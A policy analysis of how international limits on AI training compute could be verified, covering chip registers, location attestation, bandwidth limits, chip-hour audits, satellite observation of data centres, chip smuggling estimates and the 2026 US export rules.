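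Protection by a powerful ally only partly explains why the United States did not request challenge inspections of countries it accused of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia protected Syria from punishment in the Security Council after repeated chemical attacks. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. But Iran had no comparable protector in the convention's first years, and the United States never requested an inspection there either, despite repeatedly accusing Iran of violations.

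A more general reason is probably that accusing another state is risky. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, which is quite possible if the suspect has had time to clean up. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return. The IAEA's record with special inspections, which the agency requests itself, is only slightly better. It carried one out in Romania in 1992 at the new government's request. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

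Investigators have had more success when no state had to formally demand an investigation. The OPCW's director-general can also open one after serious allegations (International Peace Institute, 2017). In 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

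For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual patterns in computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove some of the diplomatic strain, but the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, and they would have reason to ignore a trigger that went off too often. The INF Treaty avoided accusations more simply, by giving each side a quota of short-notice inspections that required no stated reason, so a visit to a suspicious site looked much like any other.

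## Engineering studies: how a limit on compute could be checked

A government checking a rival's limit on compute has to establish where the chips are, what the declared ones are doing, and whether the rival has a large undeclared stock. Failure at one of these tasks can make success at the others less useful. For example, perfect records from fifty declared data centres provide little assurance if the rival may have another that it hasn't declared.

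*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the suspected state. Satellites need almost none, inspectors need permission to enter, and a third group works only if governments set rules for the chips themselves. Later studies have turned such lists into fuller designs. The difficulty of carrying out any of them depends heavily on where negotiators set the threshold.

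### From a threshold to a number of chips

The earlier formula for a training run's compute, $C = N s u t$, also shows how long a run would take. Take 10,000 chips of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, working at 40% of their top speed. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take them

$$t = \frac{C}{N s u} = \frac{10^{25}}{10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

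and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP about 290 days. Ten times as many chips would finish in a tenth of the time, provided the links between them kept up.

| Chips | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
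| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

*How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy published in July 2026 by the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements. Four of them name a threshold above which training is banned: $10^{24}$ FLOP in one, $10^{25}$ in another and $10^{27}$ in the remaining two. A cheat willing to wait a year would need about 80 chips to reach the lowest threshold and about 80,000 to reach the highest. The two proposals with the highest threshold also cap processing speed, one at $10^{19}$ FLOP per second and the other at $10^{20}$, which is roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster at the lower cap would need about eight years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP. A cluster at the higher cap could reach it in 290 days, so that cap slows a violation but doesn't rule it out.

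*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the lowest threshold. The researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, so they would rather set the limit too low than too high. Their draft would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Companies could keep using models they trained before the treaty but could not train them further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. The ban would immediately prohibit training runs of a size that developers already carry out. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$.

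The draft treaty also requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. The MIRI team calculates that 16 H100s running at 50% of their top speed would need 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Those figures assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers and 40% efficiency, reaching $10^{24}$ FLOP would take nearly five years. A treaty therefore has to specify how to count operations, and the draft uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher.

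A bigger difficulty is that the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to an estimate the MIRI team cites. If that continued, work that takes 16 chips two years today would take them eight months a year from now and less than three months a year after that. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Without that restriction, the authorities would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which the MIRI team considers both wrong and impractical. But enforcing it means verifying what researchers are thinking about, mainly through interviews, informants and intelligence work, because counting chips would not reveal it.

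### Where the chips are

The simple way to locate chips is to make their owners declare them and then send inspectors to check. Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to gather its clusters into declared sites and submit a register giving the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving anything. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, a rule that could have helped inspectors in Iraq, which destroyed weapons in 1991 without them present.

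Inspectors would then count the chips and leave cameras and seals behind. This is the most mature method in the field, but it reveals a fair amount of sensitive information. A rival could use the register as a list of targets, and inspectors walking past the racks may notice much that the register doesn't include.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies two bottlenecks besides TSMC's chip factories and ASML's lithography machines: the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, which TSMC also dominates. An AI chip's large memory helps inspectors tell it from a phone chip made in the same plant. Inspectors would also need access to China's own growing supply chain.

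Most of the other plants are outside the United States and China. Taiwan is a difficult case because Beijing does not regard it as a state that can sign treaties. The draft treaty cites a three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA as a precedent. That agreement lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. TSMC's factories could come under a similar arrangement if Beijing tolerated it.

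The sophisticated method, called location attestation, has the chip report its own position. Servers at known places send the chip a query, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the servers time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away but cannot make the reply arrive early.

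Attestation reveals only a chip's rough location and requires no foreign visitor, so it is much more discreet than a register. Its weakness is that an owner who extracts the chip's key can have another device answer in its place while the chip goes elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concludes that chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on the method. The MIRI team adds that the owner of an existing chip could simply decline to install the necessary software. Someone would have to find the chip first, so attestation seems able to reduce the number of later visits but not to replace the first one.

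### What the declared chips are doing

#### Switching off, or slowing the links

The crudest check is to switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. This can be done today and reveals nothing about anyone's work. The draft treaty falls back on it whenever monitoring is inconclusive, and *How to Catch a GPU* relies on the same fallback when it rates the monitoring of declared sites as a solvable problem. But a government has little reason to sign if it expects to lose the use of its data centres each time an inspector is unsure, so the problem is solvable only in a rather weak sense.

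A less drastic option is to slow the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. This connection can carry text to users but cannot easily carry gradients, the corrections to a model's weights that chips exchange during training.

A model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, produces about 200 gigabytes of gradients at every training step. Sending them once over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about four and a half hours, so a run of 10,000 steps would spend about five years sending gradients. The same connection could deliver text to thousands of users at once. Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Services with heavier traffic, such as video,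 would probably suffer too. The gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for text services also shrinks as engineers find ways for distant chips to exchange less data, and the MIRI draft would restrict research on such methods.

#### Accounting for chip-hours

A state that wants its chips to run freely can instead have the operator record every job. The checker then confirms enough of the record to show that the unconfirmed time was too short for a forbidden run.

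The share of chip-hours that an operator must account for is much higher when the threshold is low or the national stock of chips is large. At the speed and efficiency used above, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips supplies 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the operator must account for at least 68% of them. With a threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the share rises to 97%. If the state has ten such sites, each might contribute a tenth of a forbidden run, so the required share at each site rises to 97% for the $10^{25}$ threshold and 99.7% for the $10^{24}$ threshold.

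The checker confirms the record by re-running samples of it. The operator saves snapshots of the model as training proceeds, the checker picks some stretches at random afterwards, and a separate computer repeats them to see whether the declared code and data really lead from one snapshot to the next. If a fraction $f$ of the declared work is false, $k$ samples have a chance of

$$1 - (1-f)^{k}$$

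of hitting at least one false stretch. An operator hiding a $10^{25}$ run at the single site above would have to falsify about 32% of its record, and eight samples would have a 95% chance of hitting a falsehood. For a $10^{24}$ run the false share is only about 3.2%, and the checker would need 93 samples. That is still a small amount of work next to the training itself.

The formula assumes that rerunning a falsely reported stretch of computation always exposes it. But two honest runs can differ slightly, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. A cheat might also devise code and data that make invented work pass the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems.

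Re-running also requires a computer that both sides trust with the operator's model and data, which may be worth billions of dollars or have military uses. Harack and colleagues base their design on such a computer. They propose that states jointly build and verify a data centre that can run computations without revealing one side's inputs to the other. Narrow-purpose devices in ordinary data centres would supply it with evidence. A small facility could serve many large ones, but each side would have to be sure that the other had hidden nothing in the chips, wiring or building.

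#### Devices beside the chip and features within it

Inspectors also need to check the record against the hardware, in case the operator leaves out a job. Power meters are one way to do this, since a chip that is supposed to be idle should not draw full power. Baker and colleagues would use such sensors to estimate a cluster's total computation and compare it with the sum of the declared jobs. The readings reveal little about the content of the work, so Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to recognise training from power use if a state were trying to disguise it. They think it might be possible if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn how each kind of job affects the readings.

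A network tap captures far more. It copies the data passing between chips and checks for anything the declared job would not produce. The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, the family of devices for which Aarne and Petrie suggested a pair of rival processors. A secure processor beside the AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips it may communicate with. An enclosure around both could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In principle only a verdict leaves the enclosure, but a working tap has access to nearly everything the chip's owner wants to keep secret.

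The last option is to build the check into the chip. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its software carries an approved signature. With confidential computing, it runs a job in a sealed part of its memory and issues a signed statement of what it ran. Data centres already use versions of both to keep out hackers. Under a treaty, however, the chip's owner is the party being checked, and its designer may be from the rival state. Beijing would have to rely on statements from American chips, or Washington on statements from Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues discuss scanning a sample of chips and comparing the circuits with a published design, but count this as another unsolved problem.

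Training runs in the draft treaty's approval band would need none of this equipment, because inspectors would see almost everything directly. The developer would hand over all its training code, supervised access to all its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. They could not take storage devices away, but the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished version. A military laboratory seems very unlikely to accept these terms. The draft allows less intrusive procedures for sensitive sites, though its drafters concede that such exceptions may look unfair.

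#### The use of finished models

All these checks target training. The MIRI team considers it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an old one for a dangerous purpose, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems could not obviously do much to advance that research, which made the monitoring problem easier. That judgement may be going out of date. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. If AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, a rule that doesn't cover inference would miss a large part of the problem.

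### Whether there is a hidden stock

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material by subtraction, and the same sum works for chips:

$$\text{hidden} = \text{made} - \text{destroyed} - \text{declared}$$

The difficulty is that even a small percentage error in the total amounts to many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20 million. If production records were wrong by 1%, the uncertainty would be 200,000 chips, enough to complete a $10^{26}$ run in about two weeks. The actual uncertainty is greater. The taxonomy's estimate from public data leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, though governments with access to sales records could surely reduce that number.

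So checkers would also have to look for buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that would look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling units that look like ordinary commercial air conditioning. The taxonomy concludes that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but it cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

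A lower threshold is more cautious, but it is harder for a rival to confirm that nobody has broken it. A cheat would need about 80,000 chips to complete a $10^{27}$ run in a year, and a site that size is hard to conceal. A $10^{24}$ run in the same time needs only about 80 chips, which would fit in the container.

The draft treaty sets its limit at 16 chips, although the proposal expects serious difficulty in finding clusters of fewer than 100. It rates clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find, clusters of 10,000 as probably easy and clusters of 1,000 as uncertain. To find the smaller ones, it relies on each state's own authorities, who can demand declarations, go through distributors' sales records, question technicians who build data centres and call in the police, all under the observation of international inspectors. This should work well against a company that hides chips from its government,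 but much less well when the government itself is hiding them. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover that case, since it doesn't model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

People may be the best source on a hidden site. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which have precedents and need no new technology. If 200 people know about a covert site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 20 people it drops to 18%, so the small sites that are hardest to see from outside are also the least likely to have an informant. This example assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful where the state watches them closely. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods are, and discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own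 governments.

Technology is less useful for finding hidden chips, because they would not report their location. Some designers propose chips that run only with a licence that expires, so that hidden ones would eventually stop working. Older chips lack this feature, and whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's legitimate computing.

The studies disagree about how much the search for hidden sites matters. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of looking for secret data centres. They argue that chips are closer to what the agreement restricts and pass through very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* treats detection as the task that determines whether verification can work, because it is the first to become impossible as the threshold drops. Both can be right at different times. Once every new chip is tracked from the factory onwards, nobody can add to a hidden stock,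 and the existing stock will age. In the first years of an agreement, though, the rival has to worry about the millions of chips sold before tracking began.

### How the designs combine the methods

No single method is reliable enough to support an agreement, so the main designs combine several. The most extensive, by Baker and colleagues, has six layers. One consists of features in the chip, two are devices outside it (network taps and analogue sensors), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed. If three layers each missed half of all violations, independently of one another, together they would miss one in eight.

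This arithmetic assumes that the checks fail independently, but they may not. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblowing and interviews, and one that has corrupted the supply of chips may have corrupted the taps as well. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews for their study, a working paper published before peer review. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the answers are technologies that nobody has yet built or seriously tried to defeat.

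Scher and Thiergart's study has three goals. The first two, locating chips and ruling out large training runs, match the tasks above. The third is to confirm that a safety test is genuine. If one country tests another's model, it needs to know that the model it was given is the one in use, and the other country needs to know that its model won't be stolen during the test. Running the test in a chip's sealed memory could help with both, though current chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. A treaty might need such tests if it limited what models can do instead of how large they are. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is immature, so even a genuine test may still miss important risks.

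*How to Catch a GPU* finds that the eight proposals it compares overlap heavily and concentrate on monitoring declared chips. They include less on how to keep new chips inside the system or find hidden ones. This emphasis is understandable, since engineers can improve monitoring devices more easily than methods for proving that no hidden chips exist.

Nearly all of this work comes from Western institutions, which would be a handicap in any real negotiation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, is a partial remedy because it has both Chinese and Western authors. It considers how governments could turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The older designs seem to include parts of all three. Inspections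 and interviews are forms of oversight, re-run samples and cryptographic records are forms of proof, and a jointly verified data centre is infrastructure.

Shih and colleagues are more cautious than the MIRI team. They present verification as preparation for more capable systems and the more ambitious arrangements those may require. They also want the two countries to develop the mechanisms in ways both can trust. If a device were designed in California and offered to Beijing as a finished product, Beijing would have reason to suspect it, and verification is meant to remove such suspicion.

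Proof-based verification has attracted some Chinese interest. Dong's commentary from Tsinghua University, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, favours tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that disclose nothing about the model's weights or data. These methods would suit a state that dislikes inspectors, but they would not reveal an undeclared data centre, because a proof covers only the computer that produces it.

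### Timing and new hardware

The designs differ most over how soon a limit could start and how much equipment somebody would have to invent first.

| Design | What it relies on most | New hardware | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Chips gathered in declared sites, inspectors, switching off | None at first | Registers within 120 days of entry into force |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking chips, then checking their use | Little for counting, more for checking use | Inspections at once, most other methods after years of research |
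| Baker and colleagues | Six overlapping layers | Needed for three of the six | People-based layers soonest, no date for the rest |
| Harack and colleagues | Checking devices and a mutually verified data centre | Needed for both | After development work |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, the MIRI team used a longer estimate for on-chip features in the draft treaty, taken from Aarne, Fist and Withers in 2024. They had expected mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a state to take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. The MIRI team kept that estimate because it knew of no significant progress since. After development, producing new chips with the features might take about four years, while fitting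 them to old chips might take one or two if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

Baker and colleagues give no dates and are less hopeful about old hardware. They think some devices could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest network taps would need redesigned equipment around the chip, and insecure chips might need replacing. They expect that, until research advances, a state could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods.

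Part of this disagreement is about what counts as ready. Scher and Thiergart, and the MIRI team after them, correctly note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but it is also what rivals most dislike granting. The methods available now either put foreign inspectors beside a state's most valuable machines or switch the machines off, while methods designed to reveal only whether a state has complied are unfinished. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, today's tools can probably provide the transparency that a modest deal needs, but they may well expose more than the deal can survive. In an early agreement, rivals might have to settle for counting chips.

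The MIRI team argues that each year of delay leaves more to find, because chips are spreading and governments may start to build secret facilities as they grasp what AI is worth. Harack and colleagues draw a milder conclusion and recommend investing in research now, because cheaper and more discreet checks would widen the range of agreements that states might accept later.

Better checks would not stop a state from breaking the limit openly. A state with 100,000 chips in declared sites could expel the inspectors and finish a $10^{26}$ run in 29 days. The 2015 deal with Iran addressed the same kind of danger by capping centrifuges and uranium so that breakout would take about a year. The MIRI draft would allow a cap on yearly chip production but leaves the existing stock in place. It also considers destroying the chips and the industry that makes them, which might stretch the breakout time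 to a decade or more, but concludes that this benefit does not clearly justify losing everything the chips can do.

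## Tests and field observations: what can be seen of chips and data centres today

Nobody has yet run an inspection regime for AI chips. Most of the evidence about what outsiders can see comes from analysts who buy satellite photographs to follow the industry and from American officials who try to keep advanced chips out of China. Their results show roughly how well outsiders can count chips when the owners don't help.

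### Data centres from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares photographs of two large data centres with public statements about them. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the company Khazna was building 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a free, low-resolution image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows parts of the building without foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its press releases made the building seem several months further along than it was.

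The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI has about 200,000 AI chips. An image from October 2025 shows three electrical substations. The analyst inferred that one could supply about 150 megawatts because it is about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at that capacity. The utility's announcement confirmed this. The cooling equipment allowed only a much rougher estimate, that the whole site used between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

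Colossus is also a small example of outsiders enforcing a limit on quantity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and the October image shows 12. The photographs of the 35 turbines came from a plane sent over Memphis to take them. A rival government could not easily arrange such a flight, although satellites could also have counted the turbines. Residents could also complain to authorities with power over xAI, whereas no authority has such power over the United States and China.

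The photographs could not show how many chips either building held, what type they were, or what they were computing. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that this limits the use of satellite images for tracking computing power. In its study, the Federation agrees about the chips but finds the images useful for following construction and making rough estimates of capacity. It also warns that data centres look so ordinary that analysts may fail to recognise even a very large one if they don't already know where it is. Satellite images are therefore more useful for checking declared sites than for finding undeclared ones.

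### How much of the world's compute outsiders have found

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centres. When it launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of delivered compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% in early December, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 79%. The range is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

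Most of the compute missing from Epoch AI's data is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and smaller data centres often get no news coverage. But a state that suspected its rival of cheating would still have to account for the missing compute, and a data centre of less than 100 megawatts can hold tens of thousands of chips.

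#### From fans to chips

Epoch AI learns of sites from sources such as company announcements, news reports, other organisations' databases and social media posts. It then looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the cooling units can remove, and so how much power the computers use. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips:

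$$N = \frac{P}{p}$$

$P$ is the total power of the computing equipment, and $p$ is the power per chip, including its share of the power for servers and networks. For an H100, $p$ is about 1.45 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 69,000 chips.

Epoch AI calculates that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the same building, that range is 49,000 to 96,000 chips. The type of chip adds more uncertainty, since newer chips do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

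The cooling method's best estimate, for a Google building in Omaha, was within 1% of the cooling capacity given in a permit. In other cases, its estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of a reference value, but Epoch AI had adjusted the method using those same values, so it may be less accurate at new sites. At least one estimate was badly wrong. Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. Epoch AI looked again because the result was so implausible, but a less obvious mistake at a foreign site with no published permits might go unnoticed.

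#### Chinese sites

Epoch AI has also followed Chinese data centres. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Analysts concluded that buildings were running from coloured blurs over the cooling fans, which suggest turning blades, and in one case from cars parked outside. By August 2026 they estimated the site's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of the largest American site.

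A site's users can be harder to establish than its size. A larger data centre nearby, at Ulanqab, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes the chips only as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

These results probably understate what a government could learn, because intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources. But the results also depend on openness that a treaty might end. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger draws on company disclosures and a local government's notice that a building was finished. A government running a covert project would presumably stop officials from publishing such notices.

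### Whether training still needs large buildings

Watching large data centres is useful only if the biggest training runs need them. The largest successful decentralised run so far has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending chip controls. That figure is second-hand and best read as an order of magnitude. Even that run used specialised AI chips, not home computers. The essay also cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's ordinary phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

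A thousandfold gap between decentralised and frontier training runs is more reassuring if the aim is to stop a rival from matching the best models than if the aim is to enforce a fixed limit on FLOP. If a frontier run takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a decentralised run 0.1% as large takes $5 \times 10^{23}$, half the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. Decentralised runs would need to grow about twentyfold to reach a threshold of $10^{25}$ and two-thousandfold to reach $10^{27}$, so a high threshold gives inspectors much longer before they have to worry about small, scattered sites.

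Large companies spread training across several of their own data centres, linked by very fast connections. Google reported doing this for its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Each site may still be big enough to see from orbit, so outsiders are more likely to miss that the sites are training the same model than to miss the sites themselves.

### Chip smuggling as a test of counting

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls have become an unintended experiment in verification, because American officials want to know how many restricted chips are in China and neither smugglers nor the Chinese government will disclose the number.

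Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate combines two approaches, one based on known cases of chips leaving legal channels and the other on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells.

| Approach | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
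|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Other researchers have reached broadly similar results. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's builds on the think tank's and Epoch AI's uses part of the think tank's method.

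Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes notice. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a middle value of 25% chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For example, if investigators had uncovered 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% but 2 million at a rate of 10%.

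#### What the prosecutions add

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court had settled either when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. In the larger, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion through another company. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the other company had no room to store or use so many servers, and that most of them went on to China. A guilty plea in the Hao Global case gives firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. The plea deal indicates that 1,776 are believed to have reached China.

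The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Treaty inspectors would make the same comparison between chips imported and chips found, and here it left about 50,000 unexplained even though the manufacturer did the counting. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

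According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A gap this large is a good reason to investigate, though the figures could differ for innocent reasons, such as how the two countries classify goods that pass through a third country.

#### How far this carries over to a treaty

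Epoch AI's estimate spans a range of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. At the speeds used earlier, about 80,000 H100s could complete a $10^{27}$ FLOP training run in a year, so the uncertainty is about 16 times the number a cheating state would need for such a run. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, so probably no one could use them all together. Still, a cap on China's chips that relied on estimates like these would be nearly meaningless.

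A treaty would improve on this in some ways. Both governments would declare their chips, inspectors could visit the sites, and China would have agreed to the limit instead of opposing it. But treaty inspectors might find counting harder in other ways. Selling smuggled American chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. If the Chinese government were hiding chips itself, it would be unlikely to let anyone advertise them, and its customs service might stop publishing the figures that now look suspicious.

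### The American chip rules of 2026

#### January: testing chips before they leave

In a rule published on 15 January 2026, the US Commerce Department eased its controls on some chips and added checks on their export (Federal Register, 2026). It had previously reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with a presumption of denial. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets several conditions.

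One condition limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to at most half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Officials can check this from sales records without visiting China. Another condition requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. The laboratory chooses the sample itself, and it must have no financial interest in the sale and must not be controlled from China.

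A treaty could copy these practical checks, but they are strongest before the chips leave the United States. Afterwards, the rule depends largely on the buyer, who must screen its own customers, keep the site secure and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users from China and several other countries. These requirements may discourage misuse by a company with a reputation to protect, but they would give little assurance against a government that wanted to misuse the chips.

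#### November: restrictions on renting chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out this rented capacity, and even a perfect count of the chips in China would have understated what Chinese developers could use.

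The department reversed this position in a rule released on 16 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% efficiency, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP and a little over a year to perform $10^{25}$.

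The rule is also meant to cover customers who spread their work over several sites. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold applies to groups of linked data centres as well as single ones. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns, if the data centre later rents them to a restricted customer. The United States has therefore moved from controlling where chips go to controlling how their owners use them, which is much harder to see from outside.

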